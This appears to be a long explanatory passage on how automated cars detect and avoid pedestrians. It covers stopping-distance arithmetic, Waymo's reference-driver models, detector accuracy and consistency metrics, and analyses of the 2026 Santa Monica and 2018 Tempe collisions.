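People are very good at avoiding pedestrians, judged by collisions per mile. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers covered 222 billion miles on city streets and had 18,723 police-reported crashes involving pedestrians, or about one every 12 million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one about every thousand years. The real rate is higher because some collisions go unreported. It is low partly because most pedestrians never step in front of a car, and many of those who do then get out of the way.

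Drivers are worse at avoiding pedestrians who appear without warning. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) gives typical times from a signal to pressing the brake pedal. Drivers who know exactly what is coming and when take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to something unexpected but common, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds to respond to a real surprise. If a driver is looking at a phone, this time starts only after the driver looks up.

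The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers during the response plus the distance it covers while braking:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In the earlier example, with $v$ at 50 km/h and $a$ at 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 13.8 metres for any driver, human or automated. A surprised driver with a response time of 1.5 seconds travels 20.8 metres before braking and needs about 35 metres to stop. An automated car that responds in 0.5 seconds travels 6.9 metres before braking and needs about 21 metres to stop.

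The woman in the earlier example steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead, so an attentive driver stops about 5 metres short of her. If she were 30 metres away, the driver would hit her at about 29 km/h, while the automated car would stop with 9 metres to spare. At 21 metres, the automated car would only just stop in time, but the driver would have barely begun to brake and would hit her at nearly 50 km/h.

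The automated car stops in a shorter distance only because it responds one second sooner than the driver. If its software takes a second longer than it should to recognise the pedestrian, the response time rises from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the stopping distance from 21 to 35 metres, the same as the driver's. With a longer delay, the car does worse than the driver. A fast computer and good brakes therefore don't guarantee a short stopping distance. A detector that produces ten lists of detected objects a second loses this advantage if it misses her in ten lists in a row.

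By day, a driver can usually recognise a person in the open from much further away than 35 metres, so the main dangers are inattention and people who emerge from behind something. At night, the driver may recognise the person too late even while looking straight ahead. For *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (2005), Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry had ten younger and ten older people drive around a closed circuit and respond as soon as they recognised a pedestrian. With dipped headlights and glare from another vehicle, the drivers recognised 5 per cent of the pedestrians dressed in black. Without glare, they recognised every pedestrian who wore reflective strips placed to show their limbs moving.

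Without glare, the average recognition distance ranged from zero, for older drivers with dipped headlights and a pedestrian in black, to about 220 metres, for younger drivers with full beam and a pedestrian wearing reflective strips. Zero means that the drivers didn't recognise the pedestrian before reaching them, so a short response time wouldn't have helped. The participants were alert and expecting pedestrians, so people on an ordinary drive would probably do worse.

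### What emergency brakes add

In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported pedestrian crashes among cars with automatic emergency braking and similar cars without it. The cars with it had about 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and about 30 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

The reduction was about a third in daylight and about the same at night on roads with street lighting. She found no difference between cars with and without the system on unlit roads at night. She also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 miles per hour or more, or when the car was turning.

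PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool vehicle and crash data, reported a smaller effect in 2025. Cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. This figure covers cyclists as well as pedestrians and a different mix of models, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, but the two leave a wide range of possible baselines. Both studies are observational, and people who buy a car with more safety equipment may also drive more carefully. Statistical adjustments can remove only part of that difference.

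Crash counts also miss some of the benefit of emergency braking, which sometimes reduces the impact speed from 50 km/h to 20 km/h without preventing the collision. A collision at either speed counts as one crash, although a pedestrian is far more likely to survive at 20 km/h.

If Cicchino's figure applied to the human drivers in the IIHS data, and none of their cars already had emergency braking, their rate would fall from one pedestrian crash every 12 million miles to about one every 16 million. The lower rate is the fairer comparison for a new automated car, given the objection to a risk subsidy in the previous section. On unlit roads the rate would hardly change, because emergency braking has shown no measurable benefit there. Drivers often can't see pedestrians on those roads either, so an automated car could match a human driver with emergency braking and still hit many people.

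### Modelling an attentive driver

Crash records show what drivers did, but not what a sober, attentive driver would have done in the same situation. Engineers estimate this with a *reference-driver model*, which puts a simulated driver in the same conflict as the automated car.

Waymo calls its established driver model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model before releasing software. In every test scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as stepping out from behind a van.

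The simulation has to start timing the driver's response at a particular moment. In a laboratory, this is when a light comes on. On a street there is often no single clear signal, because a person may slow down, turn their head and lean forward before stepping into the road. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes Waymo's solution, which is to start timing when the first surprising evidence of a conflict appears. The simulated driver then accumulates evidence until it is strong enough to trigger a response.

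NIEON turns this into a response time with a straight line fitted to data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

$$T = c + b\,r$$

The *ramp-up time* $r$ is how long the surprising event takes to develop, from its first sign to the end of the stimulus, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. With the invented values $c = 0.5$ seconds and $b = 0.6$, the modelled driver responds after 0.62 seconds to a child who runs out from behind a car in 0.2 seconds, and after 1.4 seconds to a man who drifts off the pavement over 1.5 seconds. Kusano and colleagues make the model stricter by lowering $c$, which is roughly like choosing a person with faster reactions from the population. Waymo uses a lower $c$ for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

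NIEON then increases its braking at a constant rate up to a maximum, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models. Waymo also simulates swerves to the left and right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes. This makes the reference driver harder to beat, because a real driver has to pick one maneuver without knowing how the others would turn out.

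Finally, Waymo counts collisions and likely serious injuries for its software and for NIEON. The software has to do at least as well on both counts, for each type of conflict and for pedestrians and cyclists as a group, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with pedestrians. An impact counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of serious injury is at least 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian or 1.5 per cent for a child. The simulations use recorded or simulated sensor data, including noise, so a late detection counts against the software. They leave out broken sensors, which Waymo tests separately.

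According to Kusano and colleagues, nobody always drives as well as NIEON, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's action. NIEON is therefore a much more demanding baseline than the average driver. But the reconstructions covered only crashes that a human driver had failed to avoid, so the result doesn't mean that an attentive driver has 84 per cent fewer serious crashes overall.

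UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping uses a simpler driver model, which originated in Japan, to separate collisions that a competent and careful driver could prevent from those that nobody could be expected to prevent. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in from the next lane. The simulated driver perceives a risk once that vehicle has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess it, and starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

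At 50 km/h, these values give a stopping distance of about 33 metres, slightly less than for the surprised driver above. The figure is only illustrative, because the regulation applies the model to other vehicles on motorway-type roads, not to pedestrians. The total delay before braking is always 1.15 seconds, however quickly the conflict develops. Anyone can check such a model with a calculator. NIEON follows human behaviour more closely, but someone has to judge when the surprise began.

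In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD ("reference driver"), a successor to NIEON (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD continually updates its predictions of what other people will do and selects the manoeuvre predicted to work best, whether braking, swerving or both. It can also slow down before a conflict begins, which NIEON does not do. Waymo helped to write this benchmark for its own use, and has released the research code for non-commercial use so that outsiders can test it.

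ReD's record with pedestrians is less clear. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), a preprint by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, sets out this kind of model and compares it with human behaviour in three situations: a car in front braking, an oncoming car straying across the road, and another vehicle failing to give way at a junction. All three are conflicts between vehicles, which are a different problem from a child running out between stationary cars.

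### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary facts are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents.

The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo car, went round its front and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

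Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claims that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 miles per hour before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) attributes this figure to the model Waymo used before ReD.

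If both drivers brake equally hard, Waymo's claim implies that its car started to brake about 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 miles per hour to 6, and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14. At 17 miles per hour, it covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. An earlier start of that size is plausible, and it would have made the impact much gentler.

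But the modelled driver also arrives at 17 miles per hour. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman said that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

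The same arithmetic supports Koopman's objection. At 15 miles per hour, the Waymo car would have needed 3.2 metres to stop and had 3.6, so it would have stopped just short of her. A person driving at 10 miles per hour would have needed only 1.4 metres. If that person and the modelled driver both took one second to respond, the person would have travelled 3.1 metres less than the modelled driver before braking, leaving about 4.5 metres to stop. These estimates leave out the time that brakes take to build up force, but they suggest that a cautious driver with ordinary reflexes could have avoided a collision that the automated car's faster response only made less severe.

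The girl ran from the car's left to its right, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

A careful driver might not have been going at 10 miles per hour, though. Many parents near a school probably drive faster than that, and the speed limit where the collision happened was 25. The girl also gave little warning, since she got out on the far side of her vehicle. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school security camera.

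The car's speed a moment earlier is also in dispute. The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car had probably been speeding. The NTSB has made no such finding, and the distance doesn't prove it. The car had recently turned left from a stop sign, and if it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, gentle acceleration of about 0.7 metres per second squared would have brought it to 17 mph before it had to brake.

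NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, whether the system follows posted speed limits near schools, and how the car behaved after the impact. The investigation is closer to Koopman's baseline than to Waymo's because it includes the car's conduct before the girl appeared. The NTSB's preliminary account of 3 March gives no probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report of 9 November 2026 on a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome.

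## Pedestrians detected in one frame and missed in the next

Human drivers on city streets have about one police-reported pedestrian crash every 12 million miles. Researchers score detectors by the frame (one camera image or one lidar sweep) rather than by the mile. Converting between the two measures is hard because a car that misses a pedestrian in one frame can still detect her in the next, a tenth of a second later. Whether the car hits her depends largely on how many frames in a row it misses her, and the usual accuracy scores don't account for the order of the frames.

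### What accuracy scores measure

Mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, sums up the curve of precision against recall. Suppose four pedestrians are present and a detector reports six boxes. Testers sort the boxes by confidence and work down the list, recalculating both ratios after each box:

| Confidence | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 25% | 100% |
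| 0.90 | Yes | 50% | 100% |
| 0.80 | No | 50% | 67% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | No | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | Yes | 100% | 67% |

Recall rises in four of the six rows. The average precision over those rows is (100 + 100 + 75 + 67) / 4, or about 85 per cent. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over all object categories.

Each row also corresponds to a possible confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, a car finds two of the four pedestrians and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.6, it finds three and raises one false alarm. The score of 85 per cent doesn't show how the car would perform at either threshold.

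Pedestrian benchmarks often use a different curve, which plots the miss rate (one minus recall) against the number of false alarms per image. A common summary averages the miss rate over the range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. This works for comparing networks, but at ten images a second, even a network at the strict end of the range produces a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A car can't brake for all of them, so trackers usually wait until the network has detected a pedestrian in several frames. Waiting for a third detection in a row takes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

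Benchmarks can also be stricter than driving requires. Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 80 centimetres wide, and the detector draws a box of the same size 30 centimetres too far to one side. The two boxes then share only 45 per cent of the area they cover together. The usual threshold is 50 per cent, so the benchmark counts a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although a car would probably still brake for the person.

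This strictness is one reason scores for pedestrians look low. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, driving data that Waymo has released for research. Scores for pedestrians ranged from 55 to 77 per cent on a version of average precision that also penalises misjudging which way a person is facing. When they gave one detector four successive lidar sweeps instead of one, its score rose from 76 to 81 per cent. The score combines misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes over every possible threshold, so 77 per cent doesn't mean that a car would miss 23 per cent of pedestrians. Robotaxi companies may also have better detectors than those researchers can download.

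A car's designers have to choose one threshold, and the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $c$ be the confidence that a pedestrian is there, $M$ the cost of failing to brake for a real pedestrian and $F$ the cost of braking for nobody. If the confidence scores match real outcomes, braking is the better choice when $cM > (1-c)F$, or

$$c > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed pedestrian is 99 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake at any confidence above 1 per cent. But at a confidence of just over 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 stops would be needless. Passengers wouldn't put up with that for long, and the cars behind might run into the one that keeps stopping, which raises $F$. Designers can ease this trade-off by having the car slow gently at low confidence and brake hard only once it detects the pedestrian in more frames.

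### Tesla's change from radar to cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance features are an example of how false alarms affect people on the road. In May 2021, Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y for North America without radar, so these cars had to judge the distance and speed of other vehicles from camera images. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. Drivers reported that their cars slowed sharply at highway speed, without warning and often repeatedly in one trip, while features such as adaptive cruise control were on. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem at that stage.

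The timing suggests that the loss of radar contributed to the needless braking, but complaints can't establish the cause. There was about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, and nobody knows what share of these events drivers report, or how many drivers complained because they had read about the problem. Cars with radar also brake needlessly, for example when the radar detects a metal sign or bridge over the road. To find out whether losing radar made a difference, someone would have to compare needless braking per mile in otherwise identical cars with and without it.

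These complaints concern highway driving in general, not pedestrians, but they create pressure to change a threshold that also affects pedestrian detection. Drivers notice every needless stop but rarely notice when the system misses a pedestrian, because usually the pedestrian isn't in the car's path or the driver has already braked. A company that listens to its customers will therefore hear far more about false alarms than about misses. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which makes the detector miss more people.

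### Measuring consistency

Two detectors with the same accuracy can distribute their misses very differently, as detectors A and B did in the example of the ten photographs. Tung and colleagues measure this by comparing two neighbouring frames of a video:

$$C = \frac{S - D}{S}$$

Here $S$ is the number of objects present in both frames, and $D$ is the number of those that the detector finds in only one frame. Suppose two people are present in both frames. The detector finds both in the first frame but only one in the second, so $S = 2$, $D = 1$ and $C = 0.5$. People who appear in only one frame don't count. For a whole video, the score is the average over all pairs of neighbouring frames.

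The calculation needs video in which someone has labelled each person with an identity, so that the tester can tell that the person missed in the second frame is the one found in the first. Tung and colleagues used eleven videos from the MOT Challenge, a benchmark for trackers, and counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. Consistency across four detectors ranged from 83.2 to 97.1 per cent. At 83.2 per cent, a detector's result for a given person changes in about one of every six pairs of frames, or about five times a second in video with 30 frames a second. At 97.1 per cent, it changes slightly less than once a second.

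Those four detectors were published between 2015 and 2018, so the range is a poor guide to what a current car does. The finding that small changes to the images improved the scores may last longer. When Tung and colleagues compressed and sharpened each image before passing it to the detector, consistency rose by 1.3 to 5.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.2 to 8.6. Neither step adds information about who is in the street, so some of the misses must have come from details such as blur and sensor noise.

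Of two equally accurate detectors, the one with the higher consistency score can be more dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian appears in eleven frames, which make ten consecutive pairs. If a detector misses her in every second frame, five times in all, its output changes in all ten pairs and it scores 0. If it instead misses her in five successive frames, from the fourth to the eighth, its output changes only twice and it scores 0.8. Both detectors find her in six of the eleven frames, but only the second leaves a gap long enough to delay braking.

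Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, had already counted the same kind of change, which they called fragment error. They also measured how much a box jitters in position, size and shape while the detector keeps finding the object. Jitter matters because some driver-assistance systems estimate the time to a collision from how fast a box grows. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 28 metres from a stationary pedestrian. The pedestrian's box grows by 5.2 per cent in the next tenth of a second, which gives a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. If the second box is 2 per cent too short, the estimate becomes 3.2 seconds, and if it is 2 per cent too tall, 1.4 seconds. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the estimate.

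An error that stays the same in every frame doesn't lower Zhang and Wang's stability score. In their example, a detector's boxes always leave out a pedestrian's feet. They accept this because the error already lowers the accuracy score. It could still be serious for a car, because software that judges distance from where a person's feet touch the road would always place that person too far away.

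Zhang and Wang found that stability correlated only weakly with accuracy, and concluded that testers should measure both. Their sample was small, with only two detectors and several ways of cleaning up the bounding boxes, tested on videos of pedestrians and cars. Averaging overlapping boxes, instead of keeping only the one with the highest confidence, improved both accuracy and stability, which counts against their finding of a weak correlation.

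### The Stability Index

Wang and colleagues extended the idea to three-dimensional boxes, which tell a car where an object is on the road. Their Stability Index compares what a detector reports about the same object at two moments half a second apart. It first subtracts the object's real movement, so a person who walks steadily doesn't count as unstable. It then combines four scores between 0 and 1:

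$$SI = SI_c \times \frac{SI_l + SI_e + SI_h}{3}$$

The scores in the fraction compare the box's location ($SI_l$), its size, which they call extent ($SI_e$), and its heading ($SI_h$). Each is the overlap between the two boxes when only that one property differs. The confidence score is

$$SI_c = 1 - \frac{|c_1 - c_2|}{c_{99} - c_{01}}$$

or 0 if this would be negative. The denominator is the gap between the detector's 99th and 1st percentile of confidence, so that a detector can't improve its score by squeezing all its confidences into a narrow range. If the detector fails to find the object at one of the two moments, the index for that pair is 0.

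Suppose the detector reports the woman from the earlier example with a confidence of 0.83 and, half a second later, 0.55. If its confidences normally span a range of 0.9, $SI_c$ is 1 − 0.28/0.9, or 0.69. Her box is 0.8 metres wide, and the detector places it 10 centimetres too far left the first time and 10 centimetres too far right the second. The two boxes overlap by 0.6 metres and have a combined width of 1.0 metres, so $SI_l$ is 0.6. If the box's size and heading stay the same, the index is 0.69 × (0.6 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.60. With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector would also miss her the second time, although her box had moved only 20 centimetres.

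On Waymo's open data, detection was less stable for pedestrians than for vehicles. The best stability index was 74.7 per cent for pedestrians and 84.9 per cent for vehicles. Detection was also less stable for distant objects, from which the lidar returns fewer points. This matters for braking because detecting a pedestrian far away gives the car the most time to stop.

In Wang and colleagues' results, more accurate detectors were clearly more stable in general, which doesn't support their report of "no evident correlation" between accuracy and stability. Across the eleven detectors, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.8 for vehicles, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. Some connection is inevitable, because an object that the detector fails to find lowers both scores. The figures are also rough, because there are only eleven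 detectors.

The general pattern still leaves room for exceptions. Two of the detectors have almost the same accuracy for pedestrians:

| Score for pedestrians, % | VoxelNeXt (lidar only) | TransFusion (lidar and cameras) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Stability Index | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| Stability of confidence | 92.7 | 84.5 |
| Stability of location | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| Stability of size | 88.0 | 89.9 |
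| Stability of heading | 75.8 | 78.8 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that TransFusion is less stable because camera images give only indirect information about where an object is. For pedestrians, though, its boxes are about as stable in location as VoxelNeXt's and more stable in size and heading. Its lower stability for pedestrians comes entirely from its confidence scores, which fluctuate more. A car with a fixed confidence threshold would therefore be more likely to lose and regain the same person with TransFusion, and an engineer who compared only the two models' accuracy would not know this.

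Wang and colleagues trained a detector called CenterPoint to be more stable by showing it the same objects at two different moments and penalising any difference between its errors. When the moments were up to sixteen frames apart, the index for pedestrians rose from 68.4 to 73.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8 per cent. When they used two altered copies of the same frame instead, the index rose to 71.9 per cent and accuracy rose slightly to 70.2 per cent. A requirement for consistency alone could therefore make a detector worse at finding people. The extra penalty is zero when a detector makes the same mistake both times, so only the ordinary part of the training corrects that mistake.

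### Weighting mistakes by danger

Accuracy and consistency scores count a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one on the far pavement. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) propose a score that weights mistakes by the harm they could cause. They test it on three networks that date from 2015 to 2018.

The calculation starts from ordinary scores for misses, false alarms and the fit of the boxes, then lowers them. For each object the detector has missed, the software predicts the paths of the object and the car over the car's braking time plus 10 per cent. If the two come closer than a set safety distance, it estimates how hard the car would hit the object. The frame keeps 90 per cent of its score if the impact would have almost no effect, 75 per cent if it risked minor injuries, 50 per cent if it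 risked serious ones, and none if it would probably kill someone. An impact counts as deadly at a lower speed for pedestrians and cyclists than for people in cars.

A second factor lowers the score if the detector takes more than 0.1 seconds to detect an object after it enters the danger area. The factor falls steadily as the delay grows and reaches zero when the delay equals the car's braking time, which is about two seconds in the earlier example at 50 km/h.

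In one scene from a German city, the detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall 56 per cent. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, and the danger-weighted safety score is 0. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the recording to create a possible collision. Across all the German recordings, the weighting reversed the ranking of two networks. Faster R-CNN found 73 per cent of the objects and had a mean average precision of 0.64, compared with 60 per cent and 0.51 for an older version of YOLO, but YOLO scored slightly higher for safety, at 0.48 against 0.46.

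Such a score depends heavily on the weights, and it isn't obvious why, for instance, a likely serious injury should reduce it by exactly half. Volk and colleagues call any result from 0.4 to 0.6 "good", meaning a low probability of minor injuries, but they don't check these labels against real or simulated crashes. On their scale, the Faster R-CNN network that missed more than a quarter of the objects is "good". Their weighting is better suited to finding out which mistakes matter than to deciding whether a car is safe enough.

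The delay factor measures only how long a detector takes to first find an object. If the detector finds a pedestrian at once and then loses them for a second, the measured delay does not increase, although each missed frame still counts as a miss.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, start from one kind of crash, work out which sequence of misses would cause it, and count only the misses that could belong to such a sequence. This takes more work than using general weights, because engineers have to repeat the analysis for every kind of crash, but the result is a probability of a collision instead of a score with no unit.

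### How many misses in a row cause a crash

In the scenario that Salay and colleagues analyse, an automated car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and starts to brake gently about 35 metres away. Its lidar detector delivers ten frames a second. The tracker keeps the stopped car in its list through short gaps in detection, but drops it after nine misses in a row. The planner then treats the road as clear, so the automated car releases its brakes and accelerates.

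The worst place for the automated car to lose the track is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when it has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it then accelerates for 0.48 seconds, it reaches about 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left and needs practically all of that distance to stop. Accelerating for any longer causes a crash. At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames, which brings the total to 14 missed frames, including the nine it takes to lose the track. The car in this analysis has weak brakes, with a maximum deceleration of 2.86 metres per second squared. A car with stronger brakes could still stop in time after a longer gap.

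A tracker with a longer memory would help here, but it causes other problems with people. If the tracker carries a pedestrian forward for nine frames at her last speed of 1.4 metres per second, it moves her by about 1.3 metres. If she has stopped at the kerb in the meantime, the tracker now has her standing in the road, and the car brakes for nobody. If she has started to run, the tracker has her too far back. The length of the memory is therefore a trade-off between missed pedestrians and false alarms, much like the confidence threshold. Losing the track also means losing the record of how she was moving, so the tracker has to estimate her velocity from scratch when the detector finds her again. (Repeated changes of classification can do the same damage, as they did before the Tempe crash.)

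Salay and colleagues tested the PointPillars detector and found that it missed the vehicle ahead in about 5 per cent of frames. They then calculated how often it would miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames during an approach of up to 55 frames, assuming that each miss is independent of the others. To be cautious, they counted any 14 misses as a crash, even if they were not in a row, and raised the miss rate to allow for the limited number of test frames. This gave at most one crash in about 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres if there is one approach every 500 metres, as they assumed.

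This guarantee is too weak to justify putting a car on the road, but it is an upper limit and probably far above the real rate. Almost 90 per cent of the limit comes from crowded scenes, which make up about 4 per cent of the driving. The detector missed 4.5 per cent of vehicles in these scenes, no worse than elsewhere, but Salay and colleagues had only 67 crowded frames to test it on, so they had to allow for a true miss rate of up to 11 per cent.

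The assumption of independence could instead make the limit too low. Salay and colleagues consider it reasonable for typical cars, but they expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. In another scenario, where the car misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, they treat errors caused by rain as roughly independent because rain disturbs each frame differently. Errors caused by a surface that reflects the laser badly are not independent, since the surface is still there in the next frame. By the same reasoning, a detector that misses a pedestrian because of a dark coat will probably miss them again in the next frame.

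The effect on the risk is enormous. Take a detector that misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses her in 14 given frames in a row is $0.1^{14}$, or one in 100 trillion. Now suppose that after each miss there is a 90 per cent chance of another. The first miss still has a probability of 10 per cent, but each of the next 13 has a probability of 90 per cent:

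$$0.1 \times 0.9^{13} \approx 0.025$$

The probability is now about 2.5 per cent, although accuracy per frame hasn't changed. The 90 per cent is an assumption for illustration. The table shows the results for other values and the average score each detector would get on Tung and colleagues' measure. That average is $1 - 2m(1-q)$, where $m$ is the miss rate and $q$ is the probability that another miss follows a miss.

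| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average consistency score | Chance of missing 14 given frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82% | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 50% | 90% | 1 in 82,000 |
| 70% | 94% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 98% | 1 in 39 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1 in 11 |

All five detectors in the table miss 10 per cent of frames, but those with higher consistency scores are more dangerous. A run of 14 misses can start at many points in an approach of 55 frames. If each miss has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability of at least one such run during the approach is about 13 per cent. Not all of these runs would cause a collision, because the car has time to recover if the pedestrian is still far away.

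A value near 90 per cent is plausible. The most consistent result in Tung and colleagues' tests was 97.1 per cent. If that detector missed 10 per cent of people, a miss would have followed a miss about 86 per cent of the time, and more often if it missed more people. However, the frames in those videos were as little as a thirtieth of a second apart, and a detector running at ten frames a second would have more time to recover between frames.

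Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the stopped-car scenario to a camera detector, a version of YOLO. They describe the same nine misses and five more, but their calculation counts even a single missed frame as a crash. In the weather and light they judged suitable for the detector, they put the rate of misses at about 23 per cent, after an allowance for sampling error, which means the car would crash in nearly one approach in four. It would crash far less often if most gaps lasted only a frame or two, but not much less often if the detector kept missing the same vehicles until the car reached them. Their test data can't show how long the gaps last, because they consist of separate photographs from different drives. To measure that, testers need labelled video of whole encounters, from the moment a person comes into view until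 the car has passed or stopped.

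## How changing classifications led to the 2018 Tempe crash

A car can also fail to brake for a pedestrian it has detected in time. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted that she would be in the car's path only in the last 1.2 seconds.

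The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling north at about 44 mph in the right-hand through lane, at 9:58 p.m., on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The radar supplied the first label in this timeline, and the lidar supplied the others:

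| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
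| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly, but only because of a planned right turn.

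### Why the software didn't predict that she would cross

The software predicted an object's path from its *tracking history*, the record of where it had been, and its *goal*, which depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

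Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It then had only the current position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity. When the label changed from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay still, although the car had been detecting her for 1.4 seconds. After 0.3 seconds with the same label, the software combined her new position history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle and predicted a path along the left lane, but then the label changed again.

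The discarded positions would have been enough to make a useful prediction of Herzberg's path. Judging by the widths of the lanes, she walked about 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or about 1.6 metres per second. Suppose the sensors placed her to within 10 centimetres, as in the first section's example. A velocity measured over one second would then be wrong by at most 0.2 metres per second. Projecting her path forward at that velocity from 4.2 seconds before impact would have placed her within about a metre of where the car hit her. At that point the car was still about 80 metres away and could have stopped in less than 30 metres.

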